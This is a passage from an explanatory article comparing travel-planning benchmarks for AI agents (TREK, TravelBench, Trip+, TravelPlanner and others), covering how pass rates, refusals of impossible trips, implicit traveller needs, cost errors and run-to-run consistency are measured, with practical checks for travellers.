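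The delivery rates are probably higher than they would be for a wider range of models, because Cheng and colleagues left out several that could not complete the test reliably. Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 kept sending malformed tool calls, two Qwen3 models without reasoning got stuck in loops, and Llama 3 and 3.3 mostly failed to call the tools at all.

### Newer models on related tests

Evidence on models from later in 2026 comes from tests similar to these three. *LiveGeo* (2026), a November benchmark of geographic tasks, requires agents to judge whether a journey is possible and then plan it. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged feasibility consistently in 97.1% of cases but had pass rates of only about 19% to 21% on most measures of the route itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max combined strong judgements with better routes. Kimi K3 used its tools the most efficiently but had pass rates of only about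 6% on most route measures.

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), also from November, has models route cars to their destinations without conflicts. On its 200 hard problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% at the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts with feedback. GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5% and 39.5%, and none of the other seven models solved more than 10% at the first attempt. Weaker models often failed to connect a car to its destination. Stronger models usually handled each route but failed to account for how the routes affected one another, much as travel-planning agents fail to fit a day's bookings together.

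GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the newer models, still often gave answers that broke the format or the basic rules. On a larger set of 1,000 problems, it solved 31.9% at the first attempt, or 36.7% when only well-formed answers that followed the rules were counted. About 13% of its first answers must therefore have broken the format or the rules.

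## Unstated needs and impossible requests, 2026

The delivery rate and the final pass rate suit requests that have a solution and travellers who have stated all their needs. They don't account for the wheelchair user whose hotel is within budget but has no lift, or the customer who asks for a flight that no airline operates. Benchmarks from late 2025 and 2026 began to include both cases, and the strongest models were far better at refusing impossible trips than at meeting unstated needs.

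### From a traveller type to a booked hotel

Qi and colleagues published TREK in July 2026. It has 800 requests, of which 533 have a solution and 267 do not. Its sandbox contains 212,530 invented flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 real cities. A request can name up to three of 13 traveller types, such as "elderly travelers" or "foodie", and 120 requests name none.

Suppose a disabled traveller wants to spend two nights in each of two cities. TREK's list of hotel facilities for disabled travellers consists of accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms or bathrooms, and Braille signage. If the record of the hotel booked in the first city includes a lift, the plan passes the hotel check for that city. A hotel with a gym and free Wi-Fi but nothing from the list fails, even if it is cheaper and better rated.

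The scoring program repeats this check for each combination of traveller type, kind of booking and city where the party stays. For one traveller type, hotels, attractions and hire cars in two cities make six checks. If only the hire car in the second city fails, the plan's score for implicit needs is 5/6, or about 0.83.

TREK gives its agents more information about the rules than TravelPlanner did. It instructs them to treat the traveller type as "a REQUIREMENT, not flavour text" and to work out which facilities it implies. They don't see the lists, but they can filter searches by facility, and every search result shows what a hotel or attraction offers. A free tool also gives them the minimum travel time between two places, using the scoring program's formula.

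### What makes a task perfect

A program calculates all nine of TREK's measures without a language model as judge. Eight apply to solvable requests and cover whether the plan includes everything the user named, uses only entries in the database, meets the implicit needs, visits every city, stays within budget, keeps to opening hours, and leaves enough time to travel between stops. Visiting every city counts as two measures, one for single-city trips and one for longer routes. The ninth measure applies to infeasible requests.

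Some measures give partial credit. A plan that exceeds the budget by a fraction $x$ scores $e^{-4x}$ for its budget, so overspending by 25% scores 0.37 and overspending by 50% scores 0.14.

The main result is the task-perfect rate, the share of tasks on which the agent gets full marks on every measure that applies and passes four hard gates. A plan fails a gate if it books nothing, invents any entry, puts most of its visits outside opening hours, or omits something the user asked for by name. Each of these faults also loses marks on one of the nine measures, so a plan with full marks should pass the gates anyway. On solvable requests, the task-perfect rate is in effect a final pass rate that also covers implicit needs.

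Every task comes with a reference answer that gets full marks from the same program. The answer is an itinerary if the request is solvable and a refusal with the right reason if it is infeasible. Ten doctoral researchers and five people from the travel industry rated the itineraries for realism and whether a traveller could follow them, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. Itineraries that scored badly or divided the raters were revised.

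### The results of July 2026

Qi and colleagues ran 15 models once each, with a limit of 15 tool calls per task, not counting the free tools. GPT-5.6 produced a perfect plan for 246 of the 533 solvable requests, or 46.2%. The median model's rate was 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova-Pro produced no perfect plans. The table shows six of the models. "Needs met" means the plan met every stated and implicit need, including the budget. "Workable schedule" covers opening hours and travel times.

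| Model | Perfect plans | Needs met | Nothing invented | Workable schedule | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 50.7% | 94.9% | 86.3% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 32.8% | 92.9% | 44.8% | 93.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6% | 22.7% | 86.9% | 26.5% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 30.2% | 94.6% | 14.1% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 6.9% | 60.0% | 3.9% | 23.2% |
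| Nova-Pro | 0.0% | 5.1% | 72.2% | 6.8% | 59.9% |

GPT-5.6 met all the needs in 50.7% of its tasks and was perfect on 46.2%, so correcting every invented entry and unworkable schedule would have raised its perfect rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The same corrections would have raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate by about 25 points.

The check for invented entries also flags real places that are not in TREK's invented world. For a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Nova-Pro booked hotels from the database but then added two famous landmarks, Hagia Sophia and the White Tower, which failed the check.

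GPT-5.6 may not have invented any entries. Its error rates imply that it misjudged 27 solvable requests as impossible or submitted no answer for them, and it also failed the check for invented entries on 27 tasks. If an empty plan fails that check, as seems likely, these are the same 27 tasks. GPT-5.6 would then have delivered plans for 506 of the solvable requests, and just under half of those plans were perfect.

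The choice of models limits what the results show about the best agents of mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude models were unavailable where the researchers ran the tests. The only Google model tested was Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model, so there are no results for Gemini. Qi and colleagues therefore treat 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best models could do. The results also exclude models released since July.

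### Why implicit needs are the last obstacle

Failure rates for each requirement show how the strongest model differs from the rest. The rate for visiting every city covers only multi-city trips, and the rate for traveller facilities covers only requests that name a traveller type.

| Requirement | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nova-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities for the traveller type | 53.7% | 73.1% | 77.3% | 89.6% |
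| Enough travel time between stops | 13.3% | 50.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Everything the user named, no gaps | 12.8% | 19.3% | 15.0% | 78.2% |
| Every city visited | 9.6% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 37.9% |
| Visits within opening hours | 5.4% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 59.5% |
| Within budget | 5.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 27.0% |
| Nothing invented | 5.1% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 27.8% |

Nova-Pro failed often on every requirement. DeepSeek-V3.2 handled most requirements about as well as GPT-5.6, but its travel-time errors alone were enough to make 85.4% of its plans fail. Qwen3-Next-80B looked up travel times with the free tool on 95.6% of tasks, more than any other model, and still failed this check 93.8% of the time, so the difficulty was not in looking them up.

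GPT-5.6 had mostly solved these problems, and the remaining difficulty was finding the facilities the traveller needs. Like the hidden limits in DeepPlanning, these needs are not stated in the request, so the agent has to work out what they are and meet them for each kind of booking in each city. The budget can also restrict the choice, because in about half of the solvable requests it is only 2% to 10% above the price of the cheapest valid plan.

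The number of checks explains part of the failure rate. If an agent passes each check 88% of the time and the checks are independent, it will pass all six in the two-city example about 46% of the time ($0.88^6 \approx 0.46$). GPT-5.6 passed all of them on 46.3% of the requests that named a traveller type. The comparison is rough because the number of checks varies between requests, but it suggests that GPT-5.6 may have booked suitable facilities far more often than the 53.7% failure rate implies.

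More deliberation didn't obviously help. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length, did worse than Kimi-K2.5, but they are also different versions. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, while Amazon's Nova-2-Lite used 324,000 and completed 2.6% of tasks perfectly.

### Whether a facility list captures a need

Qi and colleagues cite surveys and official statistics to show that their traveller types exist and have distinct concerns. They acknowledge that this evidence does not establish that their lists of facilities for each type are correct. For example, they found no survey reporting how many people travelling with animals need a pet relief area. They chose facilities that a program could look up and published the lists so that others could dispute them.

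TREK is lenient in some respects, and a plan with full marks could still be unusable for the traveller it was made for. A single facility from the list is enough to pass a check, so a hotel with Braille signs but no lift passes for a disabled traveller who uses a wheelchair. A hotel with "durable flooring" passes for someone with a dog, even if it doesn't admit dogs. For attractions, the program counts only the most suitable one in each city, so the traveller might be unable to enter the others.

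In other cases the lists require things a traveller may not want. A couple's hotel must have a bathtub or jacuzzi, a scenic villa or a spa, so a plan with a plain double room fails even if the couple would be happy with it. A luxury traveller's five-star hotel gets only half marks if it has no spa, gym, premium bedding or bar.

Fixed categories can also build in prejudice. An earlier version of TREK treated 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including disabled travellers with nightlife enthusiasts, and elderly travellers with women travelling alone. The researchers dropped the list after they found thousands of hotels and other places in the sandbox that served both types in each pair. They kept only the conflict between budget and luxury travel, and contradictions such as a solo traveller in a party of four.

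The request also states the traveller type. Real customers are more likely to mention that their grandmother struggles with stairs, and an agent would have to infer from that that she needs a lift. Qi and colleagues leave this harder test to future work. People also rated only the reference itineraries, not the agents' plans. The implicit-need score is therefore good evidence of whether an agent acts on a stated traveller type, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular traveller could use the plan.

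### When the right answer is no plan

TREK has 267 infeasible requests. Of these, 89 name a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in the sandbox, 89 require a flight between cities with no direct service, and 89 have a budget below the lowest possible cost. One request is for a three-day round trip from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France. No direct flight connects the two cities, so the agent should decline and say why. The scoring program determines the reason independently and gives credit only if the agent declines and states the same reason.

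A plain delivery rate would count a correct refusal as a failure to deliver, as TravelPlanner does with any refusal. For example, suppose two agents each produce perfect plans for 246 of the 533 solvable requests, as GPT-5.6 did. Both write a plan for every solvable request, but Agent A also writes plans for the impossible ones, while Agent B correctly refuses them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
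| Plans delivered | 800 | 533 |
| Delivery rate | 100% | 66.6% |
| Valid plans | 246 | 246 |
| Final pass rate | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Correct refusals | 0 | 267 |
| Correct responses of either kind | 30.8% | 64.1% |

The worse agent has the higher delivery rate, and the two agents have the same final pass rate. Counting correct refusals together with valid plans separates them, but an agent could raise this combined figure by refusing correctly more often, without planning any better. Qi and colleagues therefore report the rates of correct refusals and valid plans separately.

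GPT-5.6 refused 259 of the 267 infeasible requests (97.0%) for the right reason, while Qwen3-Next-80B did so for 62 (23.2%). How well a model refused did not depend closely on how well it planned. Nova-Pro handled 59.9% of the infeasible requests correctly but produced no perfect plans.

The high scores are partly due to the instructions, which list the three possible reasons and tell agents to look up a named place before declaring that it doesn't exist. The instructions also rule out connecting flights, which the Addis Ababa request does not mention. A travel agent would offer that customer a connecting flight. TREK gives no credit for suggesting one, although the solver system that Hao and colleagues built in 2024 could already propose changes to an impossible request.

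### Asking first, and keeping up with changes

An agent can also respond to a request by asking a question. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes *TravelBench*, a benchmark built from requests by users of Amap, Alibaba's map service. In 500 of the tasks, a language model plays the user and holds a profile of preferences that the agent can't see, so the agent has to ask. To select these tasks, the researchers had two models attempt each request three times each, and kept only the requests that led to a question in all six runs. Another 500 tasks need no questions, and 100 are unsolvable.

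A language model scores the solvable tasks out of 100, with deductions for faulty tool calls. On the unsolvable ones, the agent only has to say in its first response that it can't do the task.

| Model | Must ask the user | No questions needed | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0% |

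DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on the solvable tasks but recognized only about half of the unsolvable ones, while Kimi-K2-0925 did nearly the reverse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that planning and recognizing an impossible task are distinct abilities. Their refusal scores are weaker evidence than TREK's because the agents apparently received the instruction to declare a task unsolvable only when it was unsolvable. An agent that gave up on every task would get a refusal score of 100%. TREK gives the same instructions for every request, so an agent that refuses too readily produces fewer perfect plans.

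*TravelBench* also uses "unsolvable" more broadly, to include requests for which the agent has no suitable tool, such as setting a reminder, and requests that lack necessary details. In a conversation, it would be sensible to ask for the missing details.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 153 conversations with 570 user messages. After each message, the agent must decide whether to plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution exists. If it chooses wrongly, its plan isn't scored. The traveller's needs also change during a conversation, for instance when someone joins the party, the budget shrinks or the weather closes an attraction.

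Gemma-4-31B chose the right type of response most often, at 90.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 18 models overall, did so 85.4% of the time. After a disruption such as bad weather, it chose the right type of response in 90% of cases but scored only 0.60 out of 1 for making the requested changes to its plan. In the longest and most varied conversations, an ambiguous message at the third turn lowered that score to 0.41. It also lost track of earlier requests as changes accumulated.

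Plan-quality scores can hide a model's failure to choose the right type of response, much as a pass rate among delivered plans can hide missing plans. Qwen3.5-122B chose the right type only 33.7% of the time. Its average plan quality was still 0.64, the same as Gemma-4-31B's, because Chen and colleagues scored quality only when a plan was the right response and the model gave one.

*Trip+* also has language models judge how each traveller would experience the trip. The models found signs of fatigue in 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored plans and problems with pace, such as too little rest, in 99%. With rates this high, it is unclear whether the plans are exhausting or whether hardly any itinerary could meet the standard. Chen and colleagues accept that a language model cannot experience a tiring day, and they recommend tests with real travellers.

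### Preferences inferred from past bookings

Agents could ask fewer questions if they knew what a customer had chosen before. In *Behavior2Trip*, published in August 2026, the agent receives a short request, such as a three-day trip to Beijing, and a history averaging about 40 actions, which include clicks, saved places and bookings. If the history is full of Hunan restaurants and five-star hotels, the plan should include both.

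The histories reduced the number of questions the agent had to ask. Without them, the benchmark's own trained agent, based on Qwen3-8B, needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones to match the results it got with them. But a language model wrote the histories from a list of preferences, and every booking had to match that list, though clicks could depart from it. Real customers are less consistent, booking cheap hotels for work and expensive ones for anniversaries.

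Of the 800 hard tasks, GPT-4.1 delivered a plan for 97.8% and passed four (0.5%). The researchers attribute the low pass rates mainly to users' preferences. Their figures only partly support this, because GPT-4.1 met all the commonsense constraints in just 3.1% of hard tasks, so its final pass rate could not have been higher than that even if it had known every preference. Some of those constraints are debatable. One requires hotel check-in after 18:00, and another forbids any gap of more than two hours between 9:00 and 21:00, which would rule out a free afternoon.

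The researchers also read 180 runs by several models and sorted the errors into five kinds, without reporting how common each was. Two of these, repeating a faulty tool call despite the error message and writing the plan in the wrong format, can prevent delivery. In one run, an agent based on *ReAct* forgot the user's preferences, searched again for hotels it had already found and reached its limit of 25 turns without producing a plan.

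The other three faults can produce a plan that looks finished. Agents included places that were not in the database, lost relevant details in records of more than 20,000 tokens, or ignored distances, available time and preferences. Most of the plans with this last fault were complete and correctly formatted, but travellers could not have used them as written.

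## What the gap means for someone relying on a plan

A request to a planning agent can end with no plan, an invalid plan or a valid plan. The final pass rate is the share of requests that end with a valid plan. Subtracting it from the delivery rate gives the share that end with an invalid plan, and subtracting the delivery rate from 100% gives the share that end with no plan.

### More valid plans and more invalid ones

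The table shows this split for three systems' TravelPlanner results. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 on the 1,000 test requests, while Yuan and colleagues ran the solver method on the 180 validation requests.

| System | No plan | Invalid plan | Valid plan | Valid among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 58.1% | 41.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 78.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
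| Solver method, DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% | 94.4% |

GPT-5 is a much better planner than Qwen3-32B. Over 1,000 requests, it wrote 206 more valid plans. It also wrote 373 more invalid ones, because it finished nearly every request, while Qwen3-32B often got stuck before finishing.

A user notices a missing plan at once and can ask again or plan the trip by hand. An invalid plan looks much like a valid one, so the user may not discover the fault until a booking fails or they find a museum closed.

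How much this matters depends on what a bad plan costs. Suppose that planning the trip by hand costs one unit of effort, that a valid plan saves all of it, and that following an invalid plan costs $L$ units. With $N$ requests, $D$ delivered plans and $V$ valid ones, a user who follows every delivered plan without checking it pays, on average,

$$\frac{N - D}{N} + L \times \frac{D - V}{N}$$

This is less than one unit, the cost of not using the agent at all, only if

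$$L < \frac{D}{D - V}$$

Someone who follows plans unchecked is better off on average only if the loss from a bad plan is less than a certain multiple of the effort of planning the trip by hand. This limit is about 1.01 for Qwen3-32B, 1.27 for GPT-5 and 18 for the solver method. A lost night's lodging would usually exceed the limit for GPT-5.

These figures accept TravelPlanner's definition of "invalid". Under a looser standard that ignores most of the unstated rules, GPT-5 produces a usable plan 71.1% of the time and a faulty one 28.7% of the time, and its limit rises to about 3.5. Qwen3-32B produces a usable plan 7.2% of the time and a faulty one 34.7% of the time, so the stronger model produces more usable plans and fewer faulty ones. But the looser standard is too generous, since it accepts a plan with no journey home.

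Newer models have not eliminated invalid plans. About half of the plans that GPT-5.6 delivered for TREK's solvable requests had at least one fault.

### The same final pass rate with half the checking

Two hypothetical systems each have a final pass rate of 45%. System A delivers a plan for every request, while System B delivers one for half of the requests and nothing for the rest.

| For 100 requests | System A | System B |
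|---|---|---|
| Plans delivered | 100 | 50 |
| Valid plans | 45 | 45 |
| Invalid plans | 55 | 5 |
| Chance that a delivered plan is valid | 45% | 90% |
| Plans to check for each valid one | 2.2 | 1.1 |

TravelPlanner's annotators took about twelve minutes to write a plan. At that rate, planning 100 trips without an agent would take 1,200 minutes. Suppose that checking a plan takes six minutes and catches every fault. With System A, the user takes 600 minutes to check the plans and 660 to plan the 55 failed trips by hand, for a total of 1,260. With System B, the checks take 300 minutes and the total is 960.

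In practice, a user won't catch every invalid plan. If the user catches four out of five, they will accept 11 invalid plans from System A and one from System B. About 80% of the plans they accept from System A will then be valid, compared with 98% from System B.

System B's advantage comes from selective delivery, which means withholding a plan unless it has passed a check. A low delivery rate alone doesn't show that a system does this. Qwen3-32B delivered fewer than half of its plans, and almost all of the plans it delivered were invalid.

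The solver method produces a plan only when all eight commonsense constraints hold. Yuan and colleagues count this as a weakness, because the method can't offer a plan that meets only most of them. They have a point when a traveller would happily break one of the constraints, for example by eating at the same restaurant twice. A system could avoid the problem by delivering the imperfect plan with a list of the constraints it breaks.

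Withholding plans that fail a check also helps only as far as the check is reliable. Yuan and colleagues ran ChinaTravel's hybrid of language model and search program on the benchmark's human-written requests. It delivered 63.0% of plans and had a final pass rate of 41.6%, so about a third of its delivered plans were invalid. The hybrid sometimes mistranslates a request or falls back on an imperfect plan. Yuan and colleagues' own system, Behavior Forest, delivered 96.7% and passed 68.8%. More requests received an invalid plan than with the hybrid (27.9% compared with 21.4%), but a delivered plan was slightly more likely to be valid (71% compared with 66%).

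### The agent's own total

Many itineraries end with a total cost and a statement that the trip is within budget. A language model writes that total the same way it writes the rest of the text, so unless a program does the addition, the total may not equal the sum of the items.

In the *TravelEval* case with a budget of 3,000 yuan, for example, Gemini reported a total of 2,930 yuan for items that added up to 5,420 yuan. A user who compared only the reported total with the budget would have accepted the plan.

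That case is extreme, but smaller errors are common. *TravelEval* measures the errors in each plan's costs as a share of the trip's actual cost. When the models answered directly, the average error was 6.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 27.9% for GPT-4o mini. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average error from 13.9% to 18.5%, so visible reasoning does not guarantee accurate costs.

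Adding up the items takes a minute and would have revealed the problem with the Gemini plan. But it doesn't show whether each item's price is correct, which the user can check only by looking it up.

A helpful, well-run conversation is also a poor guide to whether the resulting plan is valid. In GroupTravelBench, Cheng and colleagues had a language model judge how well each agent used its tools, dealt with the travellers and handled their disagreements. GPT-5.1 scored 85.2%, but only 1.0% of its runs ended in a valid plan. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 62.2% and had the highest rate of valid plans, at 12.0%. The judge's scores don't contradict the rates of valid plans, because the researchers had told the judge to ignore anything their scripts already checked.

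### Whether the same request succeeds every time

An agent with a final pass rate of 50% might always handle the same half of the requests correctly, or it might handle each request correctly half of the time. Most travel benchmarks can't distinguish these cases because they run each request only once or publish only an average.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this in τ-bench, their customer service test. It is called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), and it is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of $k$ separate attempts. If the agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate for that task is

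$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ successful attempts, and the denominator counts the ways to pick any $k$ attempts. The score is the average of this fraction over all tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten requests four times. The steady agent succeeds every time on five requests and never on the other five. The erratic agent succeeds twice on each of the ten. For each request, the erratic agent's estimated chance of succeeding on both of two attempts is 1/6, because only one of the six possible pairs of attempts contains both successes.

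| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Both of two attempts succeed | 50% | 16.7% |
| All four attempts succeed | 50% | 0% |
| At least one of four succeeds | 50% | 100% |

Which agent is better depends on whether the user can reliably check plans. If they can, the erratic agent is more useful, because they can keep asking until a plan passes. Otherwise the steady agent is better, because a user who has found that it plans weekend trips well can expect its next weekend plan to be sound.

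In τ-bench, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. That figure would have been about 2% ($0.612^8$) if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, and 61.2% if GPT-4o had always succeeded or always failed on each task. The actual result lies between the two, so GPT-4o evidently handled some tasks dependably and others only some of the time. The settings made the agent's replies nearly repeatable, so much of the variation presumably came from the simulated customers, who worded the same request differently each time.

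There is little evidence from trip planning itself. In DeepPlanning, Zhang and colleagues ran every travel task four times but published only the averages. GPT-5.2's average of 35.0% could mean that it always solved the same 35% of tasks, or that it solved some tasks on some attempts but none on all four.

Cheng and colleagues ran each GroupTravelBench task three times and describe their results as highly reproducible. For the four models they checked, the average of the main percentage scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points. But averages over 650 tasks would be fairly stable even if an agent succeeded on different tasks each time. If an agent had a 12% chance of producing a valid plan for each task, independently in each run, its share of valid plans would typically vary by only about 1.3 points between runs, but few tasks would get a valid plan both times.

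Better evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and allocating resources. It includes three runs of the same agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro working through Claude Code, on 107 tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average pass rate | At least one success | Three successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
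| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 every time. On the other 33, nearly a third of all tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Travel-planning agents may be more or less consistent than this one, but a single good itinerary is weak evidence that an agent would produce another good one for the same trip.

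### What to check before booking

Only 44% of travellers are comfortable letting AI plan their holidays, according to a study covered in Euronews' *What do travellers want from AI?* (2026).

In *Using AI to plan your trip?*, a guide Newsweek published at the end of November, Ullman (2026) recommends confirming opening days and reservation rules with the attraction's operator, and checking prices and cancellation terms on the booking site. For travel times, Ullman suggests entering each leg into a map with the real starting point and departure time, then adding time for meals, fuel and parking.

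In one of Ullman's examples, a traveller leaves a hotel in St. George, Utah, at 8:00 for a 9:00 hike at the Temple of Sinawava in Zion National Park. The drive to the visitor centre alone takes an hour. For part of the year the park closes the road beyond it to private cars, and hikers have to take a shuttle. If parking, waiting and the ride took another 50 minutes, the hike would start at 9:50. The fault is easy to miss because every place in the itinerary exists and the drive is possible.

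Some faults come to light during booking, while others stay hidden until the trip:

| Fault | How to find it in advance | When it would otherwise appear |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel or flight doesn't exist | Search for it on a booking site | When booking |
| Minimum stay is too long | Enter the dates on the booking page | When booking |
| Trip costs more than stated | Add up current prices | When paying, or during the trip |
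| Attraction is closed that day | Check its own website | At the entrance |
| Too little time between stops | Map each leg at the planned hour | On the day |
| Hotel has no lift or ramp | Ask the hotel | On arrival |

The faults in the last three rows deserve the most attention, because by the time they appear the traveller has usually paid and has few alternatives. The traveller will notice the first two while booking only if they make the bookings themselves. Ullman notes that Google's Gemini can suggest flights and hotels but can't book them through its links to Google Flights and Google Hotels. Layla, another planning tool, offers booking options with its itineraries.

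A traveller can also look up the facts before asking for a plan. Michelle Jensen, a travel business owner whom Ullman interviewed, was planning two weeks in Hawaii after storms had limited some attractions to certain days. She checked each attraction's website, gave the schedules to Claude and asked it to fit them together. She told Ullman that she then rechecked the result. She was right to do so, because this approach resembles sole-planning mode, in which GPT-4-Turbo still failed on most requests.

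### From the sandbox to a real trip

The closest comparison between a sandbox and live services is in GroupTravelBench, where Cheng and colleagues ran four models in both settings. The sandbox returns a stored result when it has one, and otherwise a language model makes up a plausible one. For GPT-5.1, more than 60% of the tool calls had no stored result. Even so, the average of the main percentage scores differed by at most 0.55 points between the two settings.

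This is good evidence that the sandbox is a fair substitute for the live tools, but weaker evidence about valid plans. Validity is one of the four scores in that average, so a two-point change in it would move the average by only half a point. No model had more than 12% valid plans to begin with. The same scripts scored both settings, so the comparison doesn't test whether a traveller could have followed the plans. All the trips were within China, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. Trips abroad would add visas and exchange rates.

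TREK's sandbox, with its invented flights and hotels, is further from real travel. Qi and colleagues invented the data because consistent records let a program prove that a request has a solution. Each hotel has one nightly price for a room for two, whereas real hotels charge more at weekends, sell out, and sometimes list a lift that is out of order.

A final pass rate from a sandbox could be lower or higher than the chance that a particular traveller's plan will work. It could be too low because real users may not care about every rule and can ask for corrections, which sharply raised ATLAS's pass rate on the live web. It could be too high because nothing in a sandbox changes after the agent has finished. The corrected version of the invented Nashville trip costs $1,380, including $580 for flights, against a budget of $1,400. If fares rose by 4% before the two friends booked, the trip would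 be over budget even though the plan had passed every check.
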